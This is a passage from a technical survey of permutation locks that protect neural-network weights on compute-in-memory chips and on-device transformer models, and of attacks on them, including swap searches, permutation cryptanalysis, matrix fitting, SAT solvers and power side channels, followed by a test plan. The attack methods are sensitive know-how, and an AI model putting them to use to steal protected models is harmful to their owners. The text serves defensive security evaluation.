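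The chip can turn the derived bits into a full permutation by going through the list of channels from last to first and swapping each with a randomly chosen channel at or before its position. Expanding the secret doesn't add secrecy, because a 128-bit secret can produce at most $2^{128}$ permutations, even if the layer has $2^{716}$ possible ones. That is still enough to resist blind guessing.

The function matters as much as the length of the secret. Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, generate a permutation from a chaotic sequence:

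$$s_{i+1}=\lambda s_i(1-s_i)$$

Pan and colleagues sort the resulting numbers and move the weights in the same way. The key determines the starting value $s_0$ and the constant $\lambda$. However, their printed formulas combine the selected key bits by exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ and reduces a whole string of bits to one bit. That allows two values for $s_0$ and two for $\lambda$, so four sequences in all, and whenever $s_0$ is zero, every later number is zero too. They may have intended a fraction made of all the bits, but because a long key can so easily be reduced to a few possible permutations, it is safer to derive the permutation from the key with a standard cryptographic function.

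### Delivering the key and holding it

DualSecure's chip needs only a short message to download its key, since a list of positions for 128 channels takes 896 bits.

The chip loses its key when it powers off, so it can't restart immediately the way non-volatile chips normally can. A device that switches off between tasks must download the key again before its next answer, and a drone out of radio range could not restart after a brief loss of power. Keeping the SRAM powered during sleep avoids the delay, but then anyone who steals a sleeping device also gets the key.

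SRAM can retain some of its contents for a short time without power, and for longer when it is cold. The chip should therefore overwrite the key when it shuts down.

The circuit must hold the key in usable form while the model runs. Sleep modes and downloads do not change this exposure. Sapui (2025) shows that compute-in-memory hardware can tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to targeted physical attacks.

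The key also leaks if someone can see the signals on both sides of the permutation circuit. A single set of channel values reveals the whole order if the values are all different. In a real network many channels are zero after the nonlinear step, so the attacker may need several sets. Zou and colleagues keep these intermediate values in on-chip buffers, which outsiders can't read directly. They acknowledge that an attacker might infer the values from side channels, such as power consumption, and suggest adding noise or fake processing cycles.

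### One key per device, or one for the whole fleet

Using the same key in every device is convenient because the owner programs identical weights into all of them and the server stores one order. But if that key leaks, it unlocks every device ever sold.

Giving each chip its own key limits this damage, because a thief with the key to one drone can't use it to run another. The owner has to program each chip's weights in a different order, but chips that need individual fine-tuning require their own weights anyway.

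Separate keys are less effective against a laboratory that can read the cells. Suppose devices A and B store the same weights $W$ as $P_AW$ and $P_BW$. The laboratory can match rows with the same contents and find the permutation $Q$ that turns one order into the other:

$$P_B=Q\,P_A$$

If the key for A leaks, the laboratory can now calculate the key for B. The matching would probably still work after small changes from fine-tuning, because the rows would still be very similar. In any case, the key and the stored weights from A already give the laboratory the original model. Separate keys mainly keep people who can't read the cells from using other stolen devices.

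### Replacing a key

To replace a leaked key, the owner has to rewrite the locked layer's weights in a new order. A convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and three-by-three filters has 147,456 weights. At eight bits each, they take up about 1.2 million one-bit memory cells.

Replacing the key occasionally after a suspected leak is reasonable, but frequent changes would shorten the chip's life by wearing out its cells. The new channel order may also change the rounding, so the owner may have to tune the model again. Huang and colleagues needed one or two passes through 50,000 training pictures to tune each chip's model. They ran the pictures through the chip and calculated the corrections in software.

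The owner must also encrypt the update message with a secret other than the leaked key $P$. To move weights from order $P$ to a new order $P'$, the chip only needs the relative permutation $Q=P'P^{T}$, but anyone who has $P$ and intercepts $Q$ can calculate $P'=QP$. The chip also needs a way to recover from a power failure partway through the update, when some rows are in the new order and the rest are in the old one.

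### Deriving the key from the chip itself

A chip that derives its key from a PUF needs no download. Zou and colleagues propose using the chip's existing SRAM buffer as the PUF. When SRAM switches on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip but is largely the same each time a given chip switches on. The chip has to read this pattern before writing anything to that memory.

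Other PUFs accept an input, called a challenge, and return a response that depends on the device. The crossbar can do this. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes applying a pattern of voltages to newly formed cells and comparing the column currents. It estimates that one tile provides $10^4$ to $10^5$ bits of key material, enough for several 1,920-bit Beneš keys. The owner would have to reserve cells for this, since programming weights into them would change the conductances that produce the key. The response is a weighted sum, so anyone who read those conductances through the chip's converters could calculate it.

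Temperature and voltage change some of a PUF's bits, and a permutation key needs to be exact for the key holder to get full accuracy. Chips correct the errors with *helper data*, which the owner calculates once and stores on the device. A simple version works like this:

1. The owner wants the secret bit 1 and writes it three times, as 111.
2. The PUF gives 101. The owner compares the two strings by XOR and stores the result, 010, as helper data.
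3. Later, the PUF gives 100, with an error in the last bit. Combining this with 010 gives 110.
4. Most of the bits are 1, so the chip recovers the secret bit 1.

Anyone who reads the helper data learns that the original response was either 101 or 010, but not which. Three PUF bits therefore yield one secret bit, so a reliable key needs a response considerably longer than the key.

Pan and colleagues use a stronger error-correcting code and rearrange its output so that a burst of errors becomes several isolated ones. But they encode the PUF response itself and store the result on the device as helper data. In the scheme as they describe it, someone who reads the device's memory could decode this data to recover the response, and therefore the key, without using the PUF.

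Their protocol for delivering a model is still a useful outline. The owner first sends the device many challenges over a secure connection and records the responses. When the device later asks for a model, the owner picks one of those challenges. Each side then proves that it knows the response by sending a hash, a short value calculated from the response and a fresh random number. The owner encrypts the weights with a key based on the response. For a permutation lock, the owner would use the key to choose the order of the weights before programming them.

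Zou and colleagues describe a chip that combines its PUF-derived key with a separate user key by XOR and uses the result to set the switches. They intended this for an attacker who loads a custom model whose weights pass every signal through unchanged, which would make the chip output its own permutation. This attacker can recover the PUF key but still lacks the user key. The scheme can also keep a thief from using the PUF key, provided the user key is not stored on the device when the power is off.

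Combining two secrets with XOR works in a Beneš network because every string of bits is a valid setting of the switches. In a shuffle array, XOR could produce columns with several ones or none, which would not be a permutation, so the chip should combine the two short secrets first and derive the permutation from the result.

### Sending challenges instead of keys

*IMCE* (Shao, Fu and colleagues) uses a physical unclonable function (PUF) to avoid sending keys over an open connection. The server encrypts the weights using the PUF's recorded responses as the key and sends the device only the matching challenges. An eavesdropper without the device can't convert these challenges into the key. The lock in *IMCE* flips stored bits instead of reordering channels, but the delivery method would work for either.

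An eavesdropper who later steals the device can recover the key, because the device will give the same responses to the recorded challenges. The connection therefore still needs encryption, or the device needs a user key. The server must also use different challenges for keys and for identity checks, since the device sends its identity-check responses openly. Reusing secret noise also let attackers break some locks that rely on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor.

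The PUF in this design compares two columns of random bits. For each column, the circuit counts the positions where the challenge $C$ differs from the stored bits $r$, and the response shows which count is larger. Shao and colleagues tested it against eight common machine-learning methods and a search they designed that uses knowledge of the circuit. The attacks predicted the response correctly about 50% of the time, no better than chance, whereas the specialised search was correct more than 85% of the time against an older type of PUF.

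They attribute this resistance to the nonlinear XOR in each cell, but because $r$ is fixed, the count is a linear function of the challenge:

$$\sum_i (C_i\oplus r_i)=\sum_i\big(r_i+(1-2r_i)\,C_i\big)$$

For any pair of columns, then, the response depends only on whether one weighted sum exceeds another, and simple linear classifiers learn such rules well. A designer should sort the recorded responses by column pair and repeat the attack before relying on this PUF. The random bits are also stored in the same kind of non-volatile cells as the weights, so a laboratory that can read the weights may be able to read the bits too. Storing the bits does let the owner replace them, for instance when the device changes hands.

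### Which attacks the PUF-based designs have faced

Parrini, Kar and colleagues (2025) reorder the bits inside the weights in *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference*. In an ordinary eight-bit weight, the top bit counts 128 times as much as the bottom one, and the chip applies these factors by shifting the partial results. The owner mixes up the bits before programming the cells. A PUF made of ferroelectric transistors, which hold their state without power, then controls registers that shift each result by the correct amount. The circuit adds less than 3% to the area.

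The bits of an eight-bit weight can be ordered in only $8!=40{,}320$ ways, which gives about 15 bits of key. The strength of a lock that reorders them therefore depends on how many groups of weights have their own order. Parrini and colleagues give a method for balancing security against area.

*PUFiM* (2025) stores PUF bits and weight bits together in multi-level ferroelectric cells, so one array can authenticate the device, generate the key and compute with encrypted weights.

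The attacks that these groups tested differ so much that their results don't support a ranking:

| Design | What its designers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and colleagues | Running the stored weights without the key | Accuracy below 15% |
| Parrini and colleagues | Their own set of attack strategies | The lock withstood all of them |
| *PUFiM* | Predicting the PUF from up to 10 million samples | The PUF withstood the attacks |
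| *PUFiM* | Running the model with 95% of the key leaked | Accuracy fell by more than 60% |
| Shao and colleagues | Running the model with less than 95% of the key correct | Accuracy below 30%, from over 90% |
| Pan and colleagues | Retraining the fully encrypted model on 10% of the training data | Accuracy of 88% and 96% on digits, 59% and 80% on clothing |

The encouraging results for partly correct keys in *PUFiM* and Shao's design don't apply to a channel shuffle, because both designs encrypt the weights. In Shao's design, for example, one wrong key bit reverses the stored bits of an entire row.

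Pan and colleagues' retraining attack never uses the key, so a longer key would not have stopped it. They report results for a fully connected and a convolutional network on each task. On digits, the convolutional network recovered almost all of its original 99% accuracy.

Rajendran and colleagues' test gives the least information about the key, because their attacker does not try to find it. Their group's earlier column-swapping lock kept its PUF hidden, but Basak and colleagues still recovered about 85% of the key bits in minutes by watching how the model's accuracy changed.

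## Testing a chip against attacks better than guessing

The attack by Basak and colleagues worked because each small improvement to the key made the model slightly more accurate. The number of possible keys predicts an attacker's effort only if a wrong guess gives no hint of the right key. An attacker who gets hints from the model's accuracy, from signals inside the chip or from its power supply needs far fewer tries, and one who retrains the model may not need the key at all.

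### Improving a key one swap at a time

A stepwise search needs a small set of labelled pictures and a way to try keys. The attacker can try them on a chip that accepts any key, or on a computer running the model from stored weights that the attacker has read.

The attacker starts from a random channel order, swaps two channels at a time and keeps only the swaps that raise accuracy.

A random order of 128 channels is on average about 123 swaps away from the right one. The attacker doesn't know which swaps to make, but there are only 8,128 pairs to try. Testing every pair once on 1,000 pictures takes about 8.1 million runs of the model. A chip that answers ten queries a second would take about nine days, and a computer that processes 10,000 pictures a second would take under 15 minutes. A search would need several such passes, but that is still far less work than trying all 128! possible orders.

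The hard part is telling whether a swap helped. Suppose the attacker compares two keys on the same $m$ pictures, and a share $q$ of the answers changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The random error in the measured difference is then roughly

$$\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{m}}$$

If a good swap corrects 1.5% of the answers and makes another 1% wrong, the true gain is 0.5 percentage points and $q$ is 2.5%. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error is also 0.5 points, so the attacker often can't distinguish the gain from noise. With 16,000 pictures, the standard error falls to about 0.12 points. An attacker who sees the score for every class can use fewer pictures by tracking the loss, which changes even when the top answer stays the same.

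The search depends on how accuracy rises with the number of correctly placed channels. The start of this curve matters most, because a random order has about one channel in the right place. If accuracy stays at chance until 30 channels are correct, most early swaps look equally useless and the attacker has little to guide the search. If accuracy starts to rise at five, the attacker can use it from that point to choose which swaps to keep.

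This may be why AprilPyone and Kiya's swap search failed against early shuffles but succeeded against the last one. Basak and colleagues started closer to the correct key, because a random key for pair swaps gets half the pairs right on average.

A failed search is weak evidence of safety, because a better search may succeed. AprilPyone and Kiya's attacker never accepted a swap that lowered accuracy, so the search could get stuck at a channel order that no single swap improves. Simulated annealing, a standard remedy, accepts some bad swaps early on and fewer later.

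Locks that alter a few weights instead of reordering channels can also be vulnerable to partly correct keys. *SNNGX* (2024) describes one that encrypts only selected weights. In one layer it encrypted 17 of 1,152 weights, and there are about $2^{124}$ possible sets of that size. The analysis still found this case vulnerable to a partly recovered key, and recommends encrypting at least 30 weights in any layer.

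Locking two or more layers with separate keys makes the search harder if correcting one layer brings no visible improvement while another is still wrong. Zou and colleagues saw this in LeNet, but they corrected whole layers at a time, so a designer should repeat the test with single swaps. Making the chip accept only keys cryptographically signed by the owner stops the search on the device, but doesn't help once the attacker has the weights and can search in software.

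### Watching both sides of the shuffle

Signals on both sides of an unlocked permutation circuit give away the key. Cryptographers have worked out how many signals an attacker needs, because ciphers that hide a picture by rearranging its pixels or bits have the same weakness. The attack is easiest to see with eight channels, numbered from 0 to 7. The attacker sends three patterns of zeros and ones, which together spell each channel's number in binary:

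| Channel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A (worth 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern B (worth 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern C (worth 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a crossbar row receives 1, 0 and 1 in turn over three patterns, its channel is number $1+4=5$. The three patterns identify all eight channels, even though the channels can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

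With $L$ signal levels, $n$ patterns can give a channel $L^n$ different histories. Every one of the $N$ channels needs its own history, so $L^n$ must be at least $N$, and the smallest sufficient number of patterns is

$$n=\lceil\log_L N\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 128 channels and two levels, that is seven patterns. With 256 levels, one is enough. Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, showed that about this many inputs break any cipher that only permutes. They also made the attack faster. An earlier method compared lists of possible positions, whereas theirs sorts the positions into a tree, splitting each group at every new pattern until only one input position and one output position remain together.

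DualSecure's shuffle array is particularly easy to read in this way. It works bit by bit, so a single set of channel values passes through as eight binary patterns, one more than the seven needed for 128 channels.

The attacker doesn't have to choose the patterns. Li and Lo estimate that with random binary patterns, the chance of identifying a given position is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(N-1)/2^{n}}$$

For 128 channels, that gives about 50% after seven patterns and 99% after 14. In a test on a cipher that scrambled all 524,288 bits of a greyscale picture, the attack recovered only 36% of the pixels exactly after 20 known pictures, but the hidden image was recognisable. Beyond about 25, extra pictures helped little because neighbouring pixels in natural pictures are so alike.

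Channels that are often zero cause a similar difficulty, but the attacker has many samples. A convolutional layer with 16 × 16 maps sends at least 256 sets of values through the same shuffle for every picture.

Breaking a circuit that moves channels only within groups takes even fewer patterns. An attacker who knows the groups can test all of them at once, so four binary patterns are enough for groups of 16 channels and two for groups of three. *Cracking a hierarchical chaotic image encryption algorithm based on permutation* (2015) likewise found that the structure of an image cipher, which permuted blocks and then pixels within blocks, made the chosen images for the attack easier to construct.

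Having the stored weights makes it easier for an attacker to see both sides. They can calculate the channels on the input side by running the earlier layers in software. On the output side, they need the signals on the crossbar's rows or the sums that leave its columns. Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, points out that when only one input of a linear crossbar is active, the outputs are that input's weights. An attacker who can drive one channel of an unlocked layer can compare the outputs with the stored rows and see which row the channel reached.

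A longer key adds almost no protection against this attack, since the attacker needs only one more binary pattern when the number of channels doubles. Using a new order for each session adds little either, because a single picture may be enough to recover it. The chip has to block access to one side of the shuffle, including through its test ports.

### Fitting the missing permutation

A laboratory that has read the weights can treat the unknown permutation as one more layer to train. Write the model as before, with $h$ for everything before the shuffle and $g$ for everything from the locked layer onwards. The attacker inserts an adjustable matrix $A$ between them, leaves the other weights alone, and uses a few labelled pictures $(x_i,y_i)$ to find

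$$A^{*}=\arg\min_A\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(g(A\,h(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

For 128 channels, $A$ has 16,384 entries, about a ninth of the number of weights in the 128-channel convolutional layer described earlier. A perfect solution exists, because the secret permutation is one possible value of $A$.

Ordinary training adjusts numbers gradually, so it can't jump from one permutation to the next. The attacker gets round this by allowing any matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one. Training might then produce

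$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.2&0.1&0.7\\0.7&0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest entries suggest that the stored rows belong to channels 2, 3 and 1. For larger matrices, a standard assignment algorithm finds the permutation whose entries have the largest sum. The attacker can also skip the rounding and use the fitted matrix directly, since they only need a working model.

An attacker who can see the layer's raw sums on an unlocked chip does not even need this training. Merkel notes that, without noise, $N$ independent queries are enough to recover all the weights of a linear crossbar with $N$ inputs, because the queries and outputs form a solvable set of equations. On a key holder's chip, the solution is the weight matrix in its proper order, so the attacker needs neither the key nor the stored weights.

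Fine-tuning the rest of the network as well gives the attacker more freedom but risks overfitting a small set of pictures. With 1,000 labelled pictures, this attack recovered most of the accuracy of AprilPyone and Kiya's locked models. Huang and colleagues did not test it against DualSecure.

Accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show how much the stolen weights helped, because anyone with 1,000 labelled pictures can train a network of their own. The tester should also train a network from scratch on the same pictures and compare the two accuracies. If the fine-tuned network is no more accurate, the lock has made the stolen weights useless to this attacker.

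An attacker who can't read the weights can instead record the locked chip's wrong answers, train a surrogate on them, and then fine-tune the surrogate on a few labelled pictures. This is the attack most relevant to DualSecure's purpose. The layers before the shuffle still work properly, so the wrong answers may contain enough information about edges and shapes to give the surrogate a head start.

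A longer key doesn't protect against any version of this attack. Locking several layers separately may strengthen the defence, because the attacker has to fit more matrices at once, but how much it helps has to be measured. If the owner built the model from publicly available weights, the attacker may not need labelled pictures, because the public copy shows the original channel order.

### Letting a solver work out the key

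Researchers who break logic locking often use a SAT solver, a program that finds values making a logical formula true or proves that there are none. (SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability.) The attacker needs the complete locked circuit and an oracle. Ahmed and Shamsi (2026), in *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, set out the standard attack:

1. Write the locked circuit as a formula twice, with the same inputs but separate keys.
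2. Ask the solver for an input and two keys that make the copies disagree.
3. Send that input to the oracle and record the correct output.
4. Add a condition that any acceptable key must reproduce this output. At least one of the two keys now drops out.
5. Repeat until the solver proves that no such input remains. Every key that fits the record then gives the correct function.

A layer might have stored weights 1, 2 and 4, inputs of 0 or 1, and a key that selects one of six orders for the weights. The solver might propose the input (1, 0, 0), which gives 1, 2 or 4 depending on the key. If the oracle returns 4, the first input is multiplied by 4 and only two orders remain. The input (0, 1, 0) distinguishes between them, so two queries are enough to identify the key. In a larger circuit, a good query can rule out a very large number of keys at once. Zhong and Guin (2022) argue that the number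 of queries grows only linearly with the length of the key.

Chip designers responded with locks in which each wrong key produces errors on very few inputs. Each query then rules out very few keys, so the attacker needs an exponential number of queries. *Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces* (Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2021) describes the drawback as low output corruption, meaning that the circuit is nearly always right even with a wrong key. This drawback is unacceptable for a neural network, because a thief whose wrong key caused errors on only one picture in a billion would still have a working model.

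With a channel shuffle, by contrast, wrong keys spoil most answers. The owner wants this, but it also lets an attacker learn about the key from most queries. CAS-Lock was designed to make wrong keys spoil many answers while still resisting solvers. Sengupta and colleagues defeated it by examining how the key bits connected to the rest of the circuit, and one of their attacks found the key in all 15 test circuits.

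Another defence makes each step slow instead of requiring many steps. Full-Lock does this with key-controlled switching networks, which are closely related to the Beneš networks in TDPP. McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava (2024), in *Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality*, efficiently unlocked circuits protected by Full-Lock by inferring what the hard part did and removing it. A network of switches therefore isn't necessarily safe just because a solver struggles with it directly.

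Compute-in-memory chips complicate the attack because their sums are analogue and their converters round them. CiMSAT, a 2024 attack, handles this by approximating how the storage behaves and using a version of the SAT attack that tolerates errors. Sorrentino and colleagues report that it was tested on 14 ways of hiding the contents of such chips, in 176 configurations, and broke 90% of the configurations within 1,000 seconds and 98% within about a day. Models rebuilt with the recovered keys regained high accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that a fixed key alone is not enough to protect stored weights. They don't say whether a channel shuffle was among the 14 methods, so these percentages can't be applied to one, but designers should run this kind of attack on their own circuit.

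Solvers can also handle purely analogue locks. Sanabria-Borbón, Abuellil and colleagues demonstrated an attack on five analogue locks and three mixed analogue and digital ones, using a solver that works with quantities such as current and gain.

Noise causes more trouble than rounding because, in the standard attack, one wrong reply from the oracle can eliminate the correct key. Ahmed and Shamsi therefore looked for the key that makes all the recorded replies most probable, and took a majority vote over repeated queries. If a reply is right 80% of the time, a vote over nine independent repeats is right about 98% of the time. Their full method scaled poorly beyond circuits of a few tens of gates, so they developed a faster version that chooses its queries with less computation and calls the solver once at the end. It outperformed simulated annealing given the same number of queries and running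 time.

A locked convolutional layer is far larger than those circuits, so this method doesn't threaten one directly. But the way the method handles noise is a reason not to rely on analogue errors as a defence. Noise strong enough to make the oracle useless to an attacker would also make the chip useless to its key holder.

Solver attacks become much easier when the attacker can observe one layer separately, because the solver's formula then has to describe only that layer. Blocking access to intermediate results is therefore more promising than adding key bits.

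### Measuring the power supply

A chip's supply current varies with the data it processes. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) worked out a network's architecture from simulated current traces. *PowerGAN* (2023) used simulated traces and a generative neural network to reconstruct users' private pictures, even with heavy noise.

*Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) reported the first measurements from a fabricated analogue compute-in-memory circuit. The researchers put small resistors in the supply lines of a 28-nanometre chip to measure its current while it ran the first layer of an image classifier on a brain scan. They needed access only to the supply pins of the packaged chip. The circuit processes each brightness value one bit at a time, so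 they used the largest current swing during each bit to estimate how many input bits were 1. They then added these estimates with binary weights to get the brightness of each pixel.

The reconstructed scan had a structural similarity of up to 0.71 to the original, where 1 means identical. Knowing the exact number of ones would have given only 0.92. The attack recovered neither weights nor a key, and it targeted a chip that stores weights in SRAM rather than in non-volatile cells.

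This measurement would not reveal a channel shuffle, because reordering the channels does not change the number of ones. It could still give an eavesdropper approximate input pictures when the connection to the chip is encrypted.

The total current can reveal more if the attacker controls individual channels. Let $v_i$ be the voltage for channel $i$, $\pi(i)$ the row that the key connects it to, and $G_r$ the sum of all the conductances in row $r$. In an ideal crossbar, the total current is

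$$I=\sum_i v_i\,G_{\pi(i)}$$

With one channel active, the attacker can get that channel's row sum from the current and match it to the stored rows. In the three-row crossbar from the background section, the row sums are 50, 30 and 50 µS, so the attacker could identify the second row but could not tell the other two apart. Rows with 128 cells would rarely tie exactly, though noise could hide small differences. Merkel derived the current equation to help fool classifiers, so using it to find a shuffle is an untested inference.

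### Reading weights from power and light

An attacker may also be able to recover the stored weights by measuring the chip's power use. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, attacked a digital design with four-bit weights. They first activated one weight at a time and used the power measurements to find how many of its bits were 1, but not which ones. This step could not distinguish 7, 11, 13 and 14, for example, because each has three 1s in binary.

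Mir and colleagues separated these by adding a known weight of 1. In binary, the sums 8, 12, 14 and 15 contain one, two, three and four ones, so each has its own level of power use. The attack recovered every weight in a gate-level simulation without noise. They expect it to work despite some noise because the levels are far apart, but they didn't measure a physical chip.

One cited attack recovered weights from non-volatile cells with 99% accuracy by recording the faint light that a working chip emits. A designer should therefore not assume that a tiny cell's contents are safe just because the cell is hard to touch with a probe.

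The key can leave a lasting trace. Sorrentino and colleagues describe measurements on several commercial devices in which SRAM transistors aged differently depending on the data they held, so the pattern at the next power-on revealed some of that data. A shuffle array holds the same ones and zeros for as long as the chip runs, possibly for years, and overwriting it at shutdown doesn't reverse the ageing. The chip could store the key inverted half the time, so both sides of each cell age about equally.

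Good protection against power analysis can require far more area and energy than the shuffle. For one digital accelerator, Sorrentino and colleagues list two countermeasures tested in simulation. The weaker one added 44% to the area and 90% to the energy use, and the stronger one added 214% and 356%. Mir and colleagues suggest masking, which adds a random number to each weight in one column and subtracts it in another, so that the total stays correct while the intermediate values change. *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (Ashok, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from a chip with such protection built in. The chip computes on data split into random shares, generates its own key and protects the bus between itself and memory.

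### Turning the shuffle array into a probe

The attacks that isolate one channel would be hard to carry out deep in a network, because no picture switches on exactly one inner channel. DualSecure's shuffle array might let an attacker isolate one anyway. The array is ordinary SRAM, so the circuit itself doesn't restrict it to permutations, and a column of zeros is a normal setting for a fake row. The attack below comes from analysing the published circuit, and nobody appears to have tested the attack. It assumes the attacker can write any pattern into the array.

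A pattern with a single 1 connects one channel to one crossbar row and disconnects all the others. The attacker can then measure the supply current or the converter outputs for that row, and repeat this for all 128. In a digital version of the chip, such patterns would give Mir and colleagues' attack much of the control over individual rows that it requires. The attacker could read the weights this way without the correct key.

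Zeros could also make a stepwise search easier, because a silenced channel only leaves its contribution out of each sum, while a channel connected to the wrong row adds errors. The attacker could try to match a few channels with the rest switched off, then add others gradually. Whether this works depends on how many channels the model needs before its answers improve. An attacker who sees only the final label would probably learn little from a single active row.

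A chip can prevent this by storing a channel number for each row and generating the pattern of ones and zeros itself. It should reject repeated numbers and fix the number of silent rows in advance. Those checks must cover test and repair modes too, since a port that writes directly to the array would bypass them. Beneš networks don't have this weakness because every setting of their switches produces a permutation, though an attacker can still try channel orders one by one.

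### A test plan

Before the first test, the designer should write down how much time, computing power and labelled data the attacker has, and what accuracy would make a copy worth stealing. Every test compares the attacker's copy with a network trained from scratch on the attacker's labelled pictures.

Each attack also needs a control, a lock that it should break. For the swap search, a shuffle of eight channels just before the last layer would do. If the attack fails on the control, the tester's program is faulty or its settings are poor, and the attack's failure on the real lock is not evidence that the lock is secure.

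| Test | What the tester gets | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from wrong answers | A locked chip and the labelled pictures | A surrogate trained on the chip's answers and then fine-tuned beats the network trained from scratch |
| Partly correct keys | The model in software and the true key | Accuracy starts to rise with only a few correct channels |
| Stepwise search | The stored weights and labelled pictures, but no key | Accuracy keeps climbing on pictures the search did not use |
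| Watching the shuffle | An unlocked chip and every outside connection, including test ports | The tester can observe or calculate the signals on both sides |
| Fitting a matrix | The stored weights and labelled pictures | The fitted model reaches the accuracy worth stealing, even if the order is wrong |
| Fine-tuning | The same | The stolen weights clearly beat training from scratch |
| Solver | The circuit, the stored weights and an unlocked layer in simulation | The solver returns a key that restores the model within the time limit |
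| Power measurement | A fabricated chip, known inputs and current traces | The true order fits the traces better than wrong orders, or the traces reveal weights |
| Forbidden patterns | The key-loading interface and test modes | The chip runs with a silent or repeated channel that the design does not allow |

The software tests should come first, because a designer can still move the shuffle or lock another layer before paying for a chip. Power measurements have to wait for a fabricated device, although a simulation can reveal obvious leaks earlier. If the matrix fit succeeds, a longer key won't help, and the designer should work on keeping the weights unreadable instead.

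Each of these tests needs more than one key, since some orders may be easier to recover than others. If an attack fails on all $n$ randomly chosen keys, the tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at most about $3/n$ of all keys. After 30 failures, as many as one device in ten could still be breakable, and lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 failures.

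## Permutation locks for models on phones and PCs, and how they were broken

On a phone or PC, anyone who controls the operating system can read a model's weights from ordinary memory. A company that installs its own language model on customers' devices therefore has to treat every customer as a white-box attacker. Several research groups have tried to protect such models with permutations, but attacks published in 2025 and 2026 broke much of that protection.

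The schemes divide the work between two processors. A graphics processor (GPU) stores the weights in a secret order and does nearly all the multiplication. A trusted execution environment (TEE), which the device's owner can't look into, holds the permutations and puts the data in the matching order. Someone who copies the GPU's weights to another device can't use them there, because that device's TEE lacks the permutations. Running the whole model inside the TEE would hide the weights completely, but Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) put the slowdown at roughly fifty-fold in *TransLinkGuard*.

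These locks have a different aim from the one on Huang and colleagues' chip. The device's owner is a legitimate user who receives correct answers to queries, so the lock protects the weights and not the labels. The owner can still record input-output pairs and train a surrogate on them. Li and colleagues only want to ensure that having the locked weights gives the owner no further advantage.

Researchers therefore compare each attack with a black-box reference, the accuracy an attacker reaches without using the locked weights. In most of the tests below, the attacker has labelled data equal to at most 1% of the original training set. A patient customer could collect far more, so the reference isn't an upper limit on what customers can steal. However, the TEE takes part in every request, so it could count or refuse requests, which a keyed chip in a customer's hands normally can't do.

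### One transformer layer, step by step

Most language models are stacks of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a second block of two large weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. The data for each token is a row of numbers, which serve as the channels here. The 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 uses 4,096 numbers per token.

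Transformer papers write the data to the left of the weights, so a layer computes $xW$. Permuted data is $xP$, the matching stored weights are $P^{T}W$, and the two permutations cancel as before. TransLinkGuard gives every layer its own $P$. In the table, $P'$ is the next layer's permutation, $R$ is another permutation used inside the second block, and $m$ is random noise.

| Step | Processor | Calculation | Order of the result |
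|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the attention inputs | GPU | $(xP)(P^{T}W_q)=xW_q$, and the same for two other matrices | Ordinary |
| Finish the attention block | GPU | $s(W_oP)=oP$, where $s$ is the combined information | $P$ |
| Add the layer's input and normalise | GPU | $xP+oP$ becomes $yP$ | $P$ |
| Multiply by the second block's first matrix | GPU | $(yP)(P^{T}W_a)=yW_a$, which the nonlinear step turns into $a$ | Ordinary |
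| Mask and reorder | TEE | $(a+m)R$ | $R$, with noise |
| Multiply by the second block's last matrix | GPU | $(a+m)R\,R^{T}W_b=b+mW_b$ | Ordinary, with noise |
| Remove the noise, add $y$, normalise and reorder | TEE | $zP'$ | $P'$ |

The addition in the third step is a residual connection, which caused problems for channel permutations in image networks. The addition works here because both terms are in order $P$. Normalisation uses the mean and spread of all the channels, which don't depend on their order, and the GPU stores the few weights of this step in order $P$ too.

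The TEE has to add noise because the GPU has already seen $a$ in its ordinary order. If the TEE returned $aR$, an attacker could compare the two and work out $R$, as on a chip that exposes the values before and after the shuffle. The noise also hides $b$ from the GPU. Without it, $b$ would help reveal $P'$.

Li and colleagues use the same permutation for $R$ and $P'$ because they write every matrix as square. In real models, the second block is usually wider inside. LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 channels there and 4,096 elsewhere, so it needs two permutations of different sizes. The model's first input and final output stay in their ordinary order.

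### The designers' own tests

Li and colleagues locked five language models and tested them on 20 combinations of model and task. The attacker copied everything on the GPU and trained the copy further on less than 1% of the training data. On average, the stolen models were 1.01 times as accurate as the black-box reference, whereas unprotected models were 2.5 times as accurate. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an unprotected RoBERTa model scored 94.03%, the stolen locked version 70.76% and the reference 75.80%.

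They also tried an attacker who knew the design, kept most of the copied weights and retrained only the parts around the TEE. This attacker did slightly better, scoring 78.12% on the film reviews. When run with the TEE, every locked model scored within 0.02 percentage points of the original.

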